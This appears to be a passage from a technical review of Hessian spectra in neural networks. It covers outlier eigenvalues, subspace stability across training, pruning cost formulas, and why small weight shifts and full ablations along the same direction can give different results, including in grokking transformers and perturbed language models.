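In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues studied small networks whose Hessians they could compute exactly, trained on handwritten digits and on points drawn from Gaussian clusters. They found that most eigenvalues were near zero and a few, about as many as there were classes, were positive and much larger. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* grouped the top k eigenvectors together for a problem with k classes, but noted that the gap might come after the first k − 1, and the spectra alone did not show which was correct.

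Some eigenvalues in the bulk are exactly zero, because adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If h hidden units feed the final layer, this gives h independent directions along which the loss stays constant. Arjevani proves that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss therefore has at least h zero eigenvalues, whether or not the network is at a minimum. The bulk persists even when the training examples far outnumber the weights, so too little data can't be its only cause.

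The match between the number of outliers and the number of classes does not hold outside classification. Arjevani trained three-layer networks on a regression task with d input coordinates and a single output, and the number of outliers grew in proportion to d.

There is less evidence for language models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports outliers in Pythia-160M and a fairly consistent spectrum for the larger Pythia-1.4B across finite-difference steps from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. A next-token predictor has one class per vocabulary token, usually tens of thousands in total. If the rule from image classification also held for language models, the Hessian would have about that many outliers, far more than a short Lanczos run could resolve.

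The estimate for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model can't establish a gap either. The run took ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten approximate eigenvalues of a matrix that has more than a hundred billion, so there may be many eigenvalues between two neighbouring estimates that the method missed. The run also used sequences of only 64 tokens and did not re-orthogonalise the Lanczos vectors. Skipping that step can produce spurious copies of eigenvalues, although this is unlikely in only ten steps.

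The paper takes the very large negative eigenvalues in this estimate as evidence that the model has not memorised the text. If they are not artefacts of the estimate, they count against near-perfect prediction, because a model that predicted the text almost perfectly would have a Hessian with almost no negative curvature. The paper also suggests a link to hallucination, but this is speculation.

### Why a few eigenvalues stand apart

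In classification, the outliers can come from differences between the classes. Vardan Papyan traced them in 2019 and 2020 to averages of gradients within each class. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, found a simpler description. Let g be the average gradient over all n examples and g_c the average over the n_c examples of class c. The covariance of the per-example gradients splits exactly into a within-class part and a between-class part:

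Σ_c (n_c/n)(g_c − g)(g_c − g)ᵀ

The k vectors g_c − g have a weighted sum of zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. This explains the break at nine when there are ten classes. Liao and Kyrillidis tested this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a two-layer convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In both networks, the class gradients spanned almost the same subspace as the top nine eigenvectors of the covariance, which nearly matched the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian.

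In networks like these, ten class gradients are therefore enough to approximate the sharp subspace without computing any Hessian-vector products. The link to the Hessian is an observation that Liao and Kyrillidis do not fully explain.

Distinct classes don't guarantee a gap. Liao and Kyrillidis also trained a three-layer convolutional network on the same ten CIFAR-10 classes, this time with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of each batch. Neither matrix had the clear gap seen in the two-layer network, and the overlap between the class gradients and the Hessian's top nine-dimensional subspace was only about 0.6. The two networks differed in depth as well as normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show which change removed the gap.

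Depth alone can create a gap, at least in a simplified network. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with L weight matrices and no activation functions, so that each network multiplies its input by the product of its matrices. The input coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and the nonzero singular values of the target matrix were all equal. When all the weight matrices also started with equal singular values, training led to exactly two groups of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, up to an error that shrank exponentially. The eigenvalues in one group were L times as large as those in the other.

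The factor L is the number of layers that can make the same change to the product. In suitable coordinates, every layer can change the r × r block of the product that the target uses. Their contributions add up, so each of the r² directions that combine them has L times the curvature a single layer would give. Outside the block, only the first or last layer can change an entry, because a change to any other layer is multiplied by zero there. With five layers, ten inputs, ten outputs and r = 3, there are 9 large eigenvalues and 42 that are a fifth as large.

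The data still matters in this model, despite the paper's title. If the target in the example had rank 10, the formula would give 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues and no lower group. The simulations covered depths from two to seven, so they produced gap ratios of only about two to seven, while the outliers that Sagun and Papyan reported were orders of magnitude above the bulk. Depth may contribute to those larger gaps, but this mechanism is too weak to produce them alone.

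Arjevani's explanation (October 2026) starts from symmetry. If a rotation or reflection R of weight space leaves the Hessian unchanged and u is an eigenvector, then Ru is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Unless Ru is u or −u, that eigenvalue occurs more than once. Arjevani looks for a simplified setting, close to the real one, where such symmetries hold exactly. Moving back to the real setting breaks the symmetry and splits each repeated eigenvalue into a cluster of separate ones.

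For example, the matrix S = diag(p) − ppᵀ from the Gauss–Newton formula has eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3 and 0 when there are three equally likely classes. Changing the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 breaks the symmetry between the classes, and the eigenvalues become 0.36, 0.30 and 0. With k equally likely classes, the eigenvalue 1/k occurs k − 1 times.

Something similar happens in the weight space of a three-layer network that Arjevani studied, which separates two Gaussian clusters. Removing the final layer's biases makes the nonzero eigenvalues come in three pairs. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, and the larger of those two becomes two isolated outliers. For k clusters, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers.

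The argument depends on symmetries of the data and the network, so it also covers regression and very small networks, which are hard to explain using class labels or large random matrices. Arjevani analyzes three-layer networks in detail but so far gives only sketches for transformers. On MNIST, the predicted pattern appears once the calculation uses a different measure of distance between weights.

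These explanations are compatible. Class gradients explain the directions of the outlier eigenvectors in an ordinary classifier, while symmetry explains why the outliers come in a group of k − 1 and why regression has them too. Depth raises the curvature of changes that many layers can make together. All three explanations also suggest that the subspace the outliers share can be well separated from the bulk, and therefore stable, even when the single eigenvectors inside it are poorly defined, because eigenvalues that split from one repeated value may remain close together.

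### How long the directions last during training

Measurements over training partly confirm this. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* compared the top ten Hessian eigenvectors of image classifiers at different points in training, using the subspace overlap ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²/k. After about 100 training steps, the subspace they span kept a substantial overlap with its later versions, while the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Average overlap was roughly constant for subspaces of up to nine dimensions and declined from ten onwards. Individual eigenvectors within the top subspace sometimes rotated quickly and sometimes hardly moved.

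A high overlap between neighbouring checkpoints can be misleading, because a small enough learning rate makes any well-separated subspace look stable. If the third derivatives of the loss are bounded, the Hessian changes at most in proportion to the distance the weights move. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divide the change in the subspace by that distance:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

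An overlap of 0.99 gives an instability of 10 if the weights moved 0.01 between checkpoints, but only 0.1 if they moved 1. A very long move also makes the instability small, because the numerator of the ratio can't exceed 1. They therefore report both numbers.

With this correction, only the nine-dimensional subspace was consistently stable in the fully connected network and the two-layer convolutional one. Subspaces of 5, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions were less stable, although nearly all had overlaps close to 1. A subspace with too few dimensions splits a group of eigenvectors that rotate among themselves, and one with too many includes directions from the bulk. In the network with batch normalisation, the overlap was again close to 1 but the instability stayed high.

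Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, tracked the leading eigenvector instead. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images for 100,000 steps, using three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and SAM, which steers training toward flat regions of the loss. As a baseline, they compared the leading eigenvectors of 100 untrained networks with different random weights and found an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 between them.

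With SGD, the leading eigenvector changed more and more slowly, and its similarity to earlier versions stayed above the baseline. With Adam, over long enough intervals, it became almost as different from its earlier versions as the eigenvectors of two unrelated networks are from each other. SAM fell in between. The difference between SGD and Adam held for most batch sizes and learning rates, but not when each step used the full training set.

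These results don't show that Adam's top subspace drifted just as far, because the measurements follow whichever eigenvector ranks first. Two eigenvalues that approach each other during training usually don't cross. Near the closest approach, the matrix restricted to their two directions has the form

[ m + st, c ; c, m − st ]

where m is the average of the two eigenvalues, t is time, s is the speed of approach and c is the coupling between the directions. Xu uses this form to analyse the main update direction, but the algebra applies to any symmetric matrix. The gap shrinks to 2|c| and then widens again. At its narrowest, the eigenvectors are at 45 degrees to the original directions, and afterwards they have traded places. The top-ranked eigenvector has then turned by nearly 90 degrees inside a plane that hasn't moved.

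Marjankowska and colleagues saw the gaps between leading eigenvalues fall below 10⁻³ for Adam on MNIST, so they increased the solver's precision. Swaps of this kind are therefore plausible, and measuring the overlap of the top nine-dimensional subspace would show how much of the drift the swaps explain.

The optimiser also affected how many weights the top eigenvector involves. For a unit vector with entries eⱼ, the sum Σeⱼ⁴ is roughly 1/n, where n is the number of entries that carry most of its length. For the top eigenvector in a network of roughly 90,000 weights, this sum reached about 0.1 with Adam and settled around 0.0001 with SGD. A perturbation along that eigenvector would substantially change about ten weights in the Adam-trained network and about ten thousand in the SGD-trained one. Zeroing the few weights with the largest entries in the eigenvector would nearly remove that direction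 from the Adam-trained network, but not from the SGD-trained one.

Directions computed from recent updates need the same check. Xu looks for the largest ratio between successive singular values of a window of ten updates. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the third singular value was on average 1.08 times the fourth. This gap is statistically clear, since ten equally strong directions would produce a largest ratio of only about 1.0006 by chance, but it is too small to guarantee stable directions.

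The Davis–Kahan bound uses eigenvalues, which here are the squared singular values, and the gap is only 14% of the third eigenvalue. When the window moves forward, it drops one update and adds another. If all updates have equal length, this can disturb the matrix by as much as its average eigenvalue. The third of ten eigenvalues is at most 3.3 times the average, so the gap is less than half the possible disturbance and the bound doesn't limit the angle. Xu's stability coefficient, which is near 1 for a direction that persists and 0 for one that doesn't, was 0.82 for the first update direction, 0.23 for the second and about 0 beyond the fourth.

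### A gap does not show that a direction matters for behaviour

A gap makes a direction reproducible, but its size depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a ReLU network has one weight in each of two layers, and the curvature along each weight's axis is 1. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the curvatures become 0.01 and 100. Arjevani points out that the directions with exactly zero curvature (Hv = 0) do not depend on how one measures distance in weight space, although the nonzero eigenvalues do.

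A sharp direction can also have little effect on a network's answers. Scaling up the final layer's weights and biases multiplies every logit by the same positive number. This makes the model more confident and can change the loss considerably, so the direction can have high curvature. But the top-ranked answer never changes, so top-1 accuracy stays the same.

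## Small shifts and full removal can disagree

A small shift and an ablation along the same direction can give opposite results, because they may move the weights by very different distances. Two old formulas for pruning (deleting weights from a trained network) show how distance and curvature combine.

### What it costs to remove a weight

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published the first formula in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). They started from the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss and assumed that training had reached a minimum, which leaves only the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ. Deleting a weight of size w moves the network by −w along that weight's axis and leaves the other weights where they are. The only entry of H that contributes is the curvature h along that axis, so the loss rises by

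½hw²

Suppose one weight is 0.01 and has curvature 100, while another is 2 and has curvature 0.1. Shifting the first by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005, while shifting the second by the same amount raises it by 0.000005, so the first seems a thousand times as important. Deleting the first also raises the loss by 0.005, but deleting the second raises it by 0.2, so the second matters forty times as much. To delete several weights, the method adds up the increases from deleting each one separately and ignores interactions between them.

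The same reasoning works for any unit vector v. An ablation moves the weights a distance of |vᵀθ|, so the predicted cost is

½(vᵀHv)(vᵀθ)²

For a shift of size ε, ε replaces vᵀθ, so the ablation raises the loss (vᵀθ/ε)² times as much as the shift does. If vᵀθ is 5 and ε is 0.05, the ratio is 10,000.

In *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (1993), Babak Hassibi and David Stork let the remaining weights adjust to limit the damage. Among all displacements δ that bring weight i to zero, so that δᵢ = −w, they looked for the one with the lowest cost ½δᵀHδ. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the quantity to minimise is

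½δᵀHδ + μ(δᵢ + w)

Setting its derivative to zero gives Hδ = −μeᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector along weight i, and therefore δ = −μH⁻¹eᵢ. The constraint then requires μ = w/(H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. Substituting this back gives the best displacement and its cost:

δ = −w H⁻¹eᵢ / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

cost = ½w² / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

For example, suppose two weights each have curvature 1, their off-diagonal Hessian entry is 0.9, and the first weight, which equals 1, is deleted. With the Brain Damage formula, the estimated increase in loss is 0.5. With the Brain Surgeon formula, the second weight is raised by 0.9 to compensate, and the estimated increase falls to 0.095. This adjustment never makes the estimate higher, because leaving the other weights unchanged is always an option.

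For a unit vector v, the predicted loss increase after adjustment is ½(vᵀθ)²/(vᵀH⁻¹v). If v is an eigenvector of H, this matches the Brain Damage formula, because no perpendicular move can reduce the increase. An ordinary ablation makes no adjustment, so its loss increase should be compared with the Brain Damage formula.

### A direction that is flat but essential

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu describes an "ablation paradox" in small transformers trained on two tasks. In the Dyck task, the network reads a string of 24 opening and closing parentheses and predicts at each position how many are still open, from 0 to 12. For "(())" the right answers are 1, 2, 1 and 0. In the SCAN task, the network translates commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

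The Dyck network has two layers and was trained on just 50 sequences, with 5,000 more for testing. The SCAN network has six layers and was trained on 2,048 pairs of commands and actions. Xu gives their sizes as about 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters. The second figure must be too low, because Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, counts 2,359,296 weights in just the SCAN network's attention matrices, which control how information moves between positions. The Dyck network's attention matrices have 131,072 weights.

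Both networks can grok, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. Xu trained each network from three random starting points with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. All of these runs grokked, and none of the runs without weight decay did. The Dyck networks grokked after 600 to 1,400 steps and the SCAN networks after 2,500 to 4,000.

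Xu computed the main update direction, v₁, and the next strongest, v₂, from five successive changes in the attention weights. Xu then tested the grokked networks in two ways.

Small shifts along v₁ barely changed the Dyck network's output. The KL divergence from the original output never exceeded about 0.00005, and the curvature v₁ᵀHv₁ was 0.078. In a network that had only memorised its examples, the curvature reached 1.84 along some of the weaker update directions. In the grokked SCAN network, the curvature along v₁ was 0.001.

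Projecting both v₁ and v₂ out of the attention weights lowered accuracy on the Dyck task by 0.58 on average over the three runs, with a spread of 0.09. On SCAN, accuracy fell by 0.49. As a control, Xu removed random pairs of directions from the same weights, with 20 trials at each phase of training, and accuracy never changed by as much as 0.0001. Xu concludes that removing the main update directions is more than 4,000 times as damaging as removing random ones.

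### Orientation or distance

Xu explains the paradox by arguing that the network's function depends on where v₁ points but not on how far the weights move along it. A large spectral gap keeps v₁ pointing the same way from one window of updates to the next, by the Davis–Kahan bound, and the low curvature makes movement along v₁ harmless. On this account, weight decay can shrink the weights along v₁ without harming the function.

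This explanation can't hold at every distance, because removing v₁ is itself a displacement of −v₁ᵀθ along v₁. If moving along v₁ were harmless at any distance, removing v₁ would be harmless too. The same holds for the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, so displacement must become harmful somewhere between the small shifts and the ablation. The spectral gap concerns how v₁ turns as training continues, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement, since v₁ is fixed and training has stopped during an ablation.

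A simpler explanation is that the ablation moved the weights much farther than the shifts did. Xu rejects this because the random controls removed the same number of dimensions from the same weights, but removing the same number of dimensions can move the weights by different distances. Removing two random directions from a weight vector with D dimensions removes, on average, 2/D of its squared length. For 131,072 attention weights, this moves the vector by about √(2/131,072), or 0.4%, of its length.

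The following estimates are not in Xu's paper but rest mostly on its numbers. After further training with unchanged weight decay, the Dyck network's weights had a norm (the length of the weight vector) of 15.3. Removing a random pair would then move the weights by about 0.06 at most, since the attention weights may be only part of that norm. The size of the small shifts, ε, can be estimated from the curvature. If ½ × 0.078 × ε² = 0.00005, then ε is about 0.04.

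The KL divergence can replace the loss here because the two have nearly the same curvature in a network that predicts almost perfectly. Xu reports a loss change of 0.00005 along v₁. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) gives the only explicit shift size. It applies a similar test to networks trained on modular arithmetic, using a shift of 0.005 times the norm of the attention weights. For the Dyck network, that would be at most 0.08.

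| Move | Distance | Predicted rise in loss at curvature 0.078 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift inferred from the reported loss change | 0.04 | 0.00005 |
| Shift of 0.5% of the weight norm | at most 0.08 | at most 0.0002 |
| Removal of a random pair | about 0.06 | about 0.0001 |
| Removal of a direction with vᵀθ = 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The random removals and the shifts along v₁ are therefore about equally short, and either should be harmless at this curvature. The prediction for the random pair probably overestimates the effect, because a random direction usually has much lower curvature than 0.078. Neither experiment shows what happens when the weights move several units.

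We can also estimate how far the ablation would have to move the weights to do the observed damage. When a network ranks a wrong answer first, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss at that position is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the network was previously confident and correct, an accuracy drop of 0.58 means the average loss rose by roughly 0.58 × 0.69 = 0.4 or more. At a constant curvature of 0.078, a rise of that size requires moving the weights by at least 3.2. The removed component would need to be about a fifth of the full norm of 15.3, or a larger share if the attention weights have a smaller norm.

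For the grokked network, one of Xu's plots pairs a singular value of 2.3 along v₁ with a loss change of 0.00005, which the paper describes as large motion with no functional change. The singular value measures how far training moved the weights during the window, while the other weights were also changing, so the plot doesn't show that such a long move along v₁ alone is harmless. With a curvature of 0.078, the predicted rise in loss from a straight shift of 2.3 is 0.2, four thousand times the reported change.

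The memorised network has the opposite mismatch. Its weaker directions have a singular value of 0.01 and a loss change of 0.015, but a shift of 0.01 at the reported curvature of 1.84 would raise the loss by only 0.0001. In both networks, the loss change probably comes from a separate test shift whose size the paper does not report.

### Why weight decay may favour a direction along the weights

Whether the distance explanation holds depends on the size of vᵀθ, the overlap between the removed direction and the trained weights. Xu does not report this overlap, but there is reason to expect it to be large.

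With the AdamW optimiser that Xu used, each training step has two parts:

change in θ = (gradient part) − ηωθ

Here η is the learning rate and ω the strength of weight decay. The second part points exactly opposite to the weight vector. Without the gradient part, every update would shrink the weights straight towards zero, so the main update direction would be ±θ/‖θ‖. Removing that direction from the weights would set every attention weight to zero, but a shift of 0.04 along it would rescale weights with a norm of 15.3 by only about 0.3%. A network might well tolerate the small rescaling but not the loss of all its attention weights.

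In practice the gradient part doesn't disappear, so the overlap will usually be smaller. Weight decay contributes −ηω vᵀθ to the movement along v, and Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* includes the overlap vᵀθ in its equations for how strongly the network moves along each direction. If the network moves far along a direction mostly because of weight decay, that direction must overlap substantially with θ.

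Xu measured how much of the movement along v₁ came from the gradient and how much from weight decay. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6% of the squared movement on Dyck and 88.7% on SCAN. At grokking, these shares fell to 5.3% and 0.2%, and the gradient and weight decay pushed in the same direction along v₁. Late in training, the gradient's share was 2% on SCAN but had risen to 87% on Dyck. So for the late Dyck network, weight decay alone is not a reason to assume that v₁ points along the weights.

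The singular value of 2.3 allows a rough estimate of the overlap. Spread evenly over five updates, it corresponds to a movement of 2.3/√5, or about 1.03, per update. In the Dyck runs described in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking*, Xu generally saved the weights every 200 steps and trained with a weight decay of 1. The runs with saved weights used a learning rate of 0.001, so over 200 steps weight decay moves the network along v by about 0.2 × vᵀθ.

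- If weight decay caused all of the movement, vᵀθ would be about 1.03/0.2, or 5.
- With the 5.3% gradient share found at grokking, and both parts pushing the same way, vᵀθ would be about 4.2. At curvature 0.078, removing v₁ would then raise the loss by about 0.7.
- With the late share of 87%, vᵀθ would be about 1.4 if both parts still push the same way and 3.2 if they oppose each other. The predicted rise in loss would be 0.08 or 0.4.

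The damage on Dyck requires a rise of about 0.4 or more. Distance is enough to explain this under the figures for grokking, but under the late figures it may be barely enough or far too little. The estimate also depends on which checkpoint the value of 2.3 describes and on the spacing between saved weights, which Xu set to 50 steps for one retrained Dyck run. Removing v₂ should add to the rise, but its curvature and overlap are unknown. Settling the question would require measuring vᵀθ directly for the network that Xu ablated.

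The norm of the attention weights may also be much smaller than 15.3, which is another reason for caution. Xu found that by step 20,000 in one Dyck run, the first layer's query matrix, one of eight attention matrices, had one singular value of about 1.24 and the rest below 0.001. If all eight matrices had this norm, their combined norm would be only 3.5. A displacement of 5 would then be impossible, and reaching 3.2 would require removing most of the attention weights. But the other matrices may well be larger. The query matrix helps decide where attention goes, and this network attends almost evenly to all earlier positions, so it may not need a large query matrix.

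On SCAN, weight decay dominates the movement along v₁, which makes a large overlap more likely. But the curvature is so low that removal would need to move the weights farther to do the same damage. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking* scores SCAN by whole action sequences, which have at most 13 actions and an end marker. If the ablation test uses the same score, a drop of 0.49 requires the average loss per token to rise by at least 0.49 × 0.69/14, or about 0.024. At a constant curvature of 0.001, this takes a move of about 7. If the test scores individual tokens, it takes a move of about 26. Xu does not report the norm of the SCAN weights, so removal may not move them that far. If it doesn't, the loss must rise faster than the local curvature predicts.

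In the SCAN network trained without weight decay, removing v₁ and v₂ lowered accuracy by only 0.03, and Xu notes that the recent movement along these directions had nearly stopped. Nothing in that training run pulls the main update direction towards θ, so it would be unsurprising if the overlap were small and the ablation moved the parameters only a short distance. That fits the distance explanation, but without knowing the overlap, we can't treat the result as evidence against the alternative.

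### Cases that distance alone does not explain

In some networks, a direction can stay flat over a long distance and still be essential. Suppose a normalisation step divides a layer's output by its length. Multiplying all the layer's weights by the same positive number then leaves the result unchanged. If the layer has two weights, 3 and 4, halving them to 1.5 and 2 gives the same output because their ratio is the same. A shift along the weight vector is therefore harmless until the weights get very close to zero, and at zero the ratio is undefined.

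The curvature along θ is exactly zero, so the Brain Damage formula predicts that removing the weights won't change the loss, but removal destroys the layer. The gradient has no component along θ either, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss. Under plain gradient descent, any first-order movement along θ therefore comes from weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights even though normalisation has made their scale irrelevant. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) studies this effect as a cause of sudden spikes in training loss.

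This example is close to Xu's idea that orientation matters and displacement does not, but here the orientation that matters is that of the weight vector θ. The main update direction v₁ matters only to the extent that it lies along θ. The attention weights in Xu's networks need not be exactly scale-invariant. Curvature is zero in a direction lying exactly along fully scale-invariant weights, so the measured curvature of 0.078 rules out that case. Approximate scale invariance could still make the loss grow slowly at first and sharply later.

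Two networks can also be far apart in weight space and both work well. Xu continued training the grokked Dyck network from one checkpoint with different amounts of weight decay. With the original amount, the norm was 15.3 and the accuracy 0.982. Without weight decay, the norm grew to 40.4 and accuracy was still 0.973. The norms differ by 25.1, so the two sets of weights are at least that far apart. All the weights could adjust during this training, whereas an ablation moves the network in a straight line with no adjustment. A long distance therefore predicts damage only when the direction and the kind of move are also specified.

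If removing a direction damages one task but not another, that also suggests the cause is something other than how far the removal moves the weights. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers simultaneously on addition, multiplication and the sum of two squares, all modulo 97. Removing any one of the three main directions of the whole training trajectory ruined all three tasks. One would expect this from a very long displacement, and the first of these directions accounts for 90% to 97% of the trajectory's variance.

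The same study then removed ten directions computed from the gradients of a single task. Removing the addition directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed by at most one point. All three tasks were tested after the same edit, so the distance the weights moved cannot explain the difference between them. Greater fragility could explain the addition result alone, but Xu found similar selectivity with each task's own directions, across 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Testing several abilities after the same edit is therefore a useful control even when we don't know how far the weights moved.

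### How to compare a shift with a removal

The first quantity to report is the displacement |vᵀθ|, together with ‖θ‖ and the norm of the weights that the edit can change. For several perpendicular directions in a matrix V, the displacement is ‖Vᵀθ‖. Calculating the displacement separately for each weight matrix is also useful. In the grokked Dyck network, all four attention heads in the first layer average the earlier positions almost evenly. Setting their query and key matrices to zero would make that averaging exactly even, so a large part of the displacement could come from weights that hardly matter.

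The next step is to connect the small shift to the full removal. The experimenter evaluates

θ(t) = θ − t vvᵀθ

for values of t from 0 to 1, including several small ones. At t = 0 this is the original network and at t = 1 it is the ablated one. A few negative values show whether moving the other way has the same effect. For a pair of directions, removing each one separately shows which is responsible for the damage.

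The sweep should record loss, KL divergence and accuracy at every point. Xu reports mainly KL divergence and loss for the small shifts but accuracy for the ablations, which may exaggerate the contrast between them. Accuracy can stay level over a range of distances and then collapse, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

The quadratic prediction for the same sweep is

L(θ(t)) − L(θ) ≈ −t(vᵀθ)(gᵀv) + ½t²(vᵀθ)²(vᵀHv)

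The first term accounts for any gradient left at the end of training. If the measured loss follows this curve all the way to t = 1, the small-shift and full-removal results are consistent, because the direction has low curvature but the network holds a large amount of weight along it. If the loss stays near the curve at first but rises far above it later, the curvature at the starting point predicted the effect of full removal poorly. A mismatch even at small t suggests a faulty curvature estimate or a kink in the loss.

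A norm-matched control shows whether an equally long move in another direction would do the same damage. The simplest version adds to θ a random vector of length |vᵀθ|, divided among the weight matrices in the same proportions as v. Twenty random draws, the number Xu used at each phase, would give a reasonable idea of the spread. In the Dyck example with vᵀθ = 5, each control would move the network about 80 times farther than removing a random pair did.

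This control still differs from the ablation in one respect. Removing a component makes the weight vector shorter, while adding a random vector usually makes it longer. With a norm of 15.3 and a displacement of 5, the ablated weights have a norm of about 14.5 and the control weights about 16.1. A stricter control uses a random direction with the same overlap with θ. If c = vᵀθ/‖θ‖ and q is a random unit vector perpendicular to θ, this direction is

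r = cθ/‖θ‖ + √(1 − c²) q

Removing r moves the weights as far as removing the main update direction v, and leaves them with the same norm. If both removals do similar damage, removing v is harmful mainly because v overlaps with the weights. If removing v does much more damage, the part of v perpendicular to θ also matters, and the difference in curvature between v and r may explain the extra damage.

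Trying all of this on Xu's networks would take little effort or compute. The code is public, and Xu estimates that reproducing all of *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking*, which uses the same two tasks, takes about 24 hours on a single Apple M-series computer.

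## Dominant, random and fine-tuning directions in language models

Chen and colleagues compared perturbations of equal norm in three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. They moved each model in a random direction and in the most harmful direction they could find. For Qwen, they also used directions taken from fine-tuning (further training on new data). After each move they scored the model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety, measured as the share of harmful requests it refused (AdvBench).

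### Random and worst-case directions

For a random direction, the change to each weight was drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The total distance is almost exactly σ√d, where d is the number of weights, because random variation averages out over billions of draws. With 7 billion weights, √d is about 83,700, so σ = 0.003 moves the model a distance of about 251.

Qwen2.5-7B kept its math score of 0.84 and its knowledge score of 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015, a distance of about 125. Its coding score was less robust, falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The plateau of unchanged scores is wider in larger models. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely has one, while the 32-billion-weight version's extends to nearly twice the σ of the 7-billion one's. This is about four times the distance, because the larger model also has more weights to change.

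To test the worst case, Chen and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find the most harmful direction of the same length. Every score reached its worst value at the shortest distance they plotted, so the sharp drop in performance occurs at some shorter distance. The direction they found may not be the top eigenvector of the Hessian. That eigenvector is the most harmful direction for a tiny step from a minimum, but this search covered moves that are probably too long for the quadratic approximation. The search must also have followed a smooth substitute that the paper does not specify, because a right-or-wrong score has no useful gradient.

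Each plot shows only one random direction, so Chen and colleagues also estimated what fraction of directions are safe. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. Bounds like these require few samples. If 44 random directions all do no damage, one can be 99% confident that at least 90% of directions are safe, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01.

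The 90% figure doesn't apply to other abilities, since the same model's coding score was already zero at σ = 0.006. The distance is also in some doubt, because the paper's description of the test gives 0.003 as the largest step.

### Why random directions miss the sharp ones

A random direction hardly overlaps with the dominant directions, so we could infer little about them even from a bound of 99.99%. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1. A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each of its d squared components averages 1/d. Any k perpendicular directions chosen in advance therefore account for k/d of its squared length on average.

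Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 1,000 sharp directions. About one part in 7 million of a random direction's squared length (1,000/7,000,000,000) lies in the subspace they span. A random shift of length 251 therefore moves the model by about 0.09 within that subspace, and by about 0.003 along any one sharp direction. The model would need 70 million sharp directions for their share of the squared length to reach 1%.

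A random perturbation's component along any fixed direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of weights. The random test therefore moves the weights only about 0.003 along each sharp direction, while the worst-case test can move them the full 251 along one such direction. Random shifts would also not reveal a single critical weight whose removal ruins the model, because they change that weight by only about 0.003.

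Under the quadratic approximation, the average rise in loss from a random shift is

½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues of the Hessian. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for fine-tuning. If the direction of an update is random, the expected damage is proportional to the average curvature, and a large overlap with a fixed small subspace is extremely unlikely. Real fine-tuning violates the assumption of a random direction.

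For example, an eigenvalue of 10,000 adds ½ × 0.003² × 10,000 = 0.045 to the average loss after a random shift of length 251. A shift of 0.01 along its eigenvector raises the loss by 0.5. The random shift is about 25,000 times longer, but the loss it adds through this eigenvalue is less than a tenth as large.

### What random shifts can measure

Random shifts do give information about the average curvature and the slope of a score. The average change in the score over many directions depends on the trace, as above. For small shifts, the standard deviation of the change across directions is about σ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the score.

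Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured both on Qwen2.5-7B, using Sudoku and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They tried 300 random shifts at each of nine sizes, from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Before fine-tuning, the average score stayed roughly level and the spread grew in proportion to σ, as expected from a slope with little average curvature. After fine-tuning on 800 of the puzzles, the average fell clearly as σ grew. By the end of the Sudoku training, shifts of σ = 0.001 left the score several standard deviations below its unshifted value.

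Fine-tuning had brought the model close to a peak in the puzzle score, where most changes to its weights lower the score. The width of a plateau therefore depends partly on how far training has optimised the skill being measured. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the plateau is narrower for coding than for general knowledge.

Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned the model with evolution strategies, a method that uses random shifts to the model's parameters in place of computed gradients. Each step tries 30 shifts, weights each one by its score relative to the others, and moves the model along the weighted average. Partway through training, all 30 shifted models began to score below the current model, but moving along the weighted average kept improving it.

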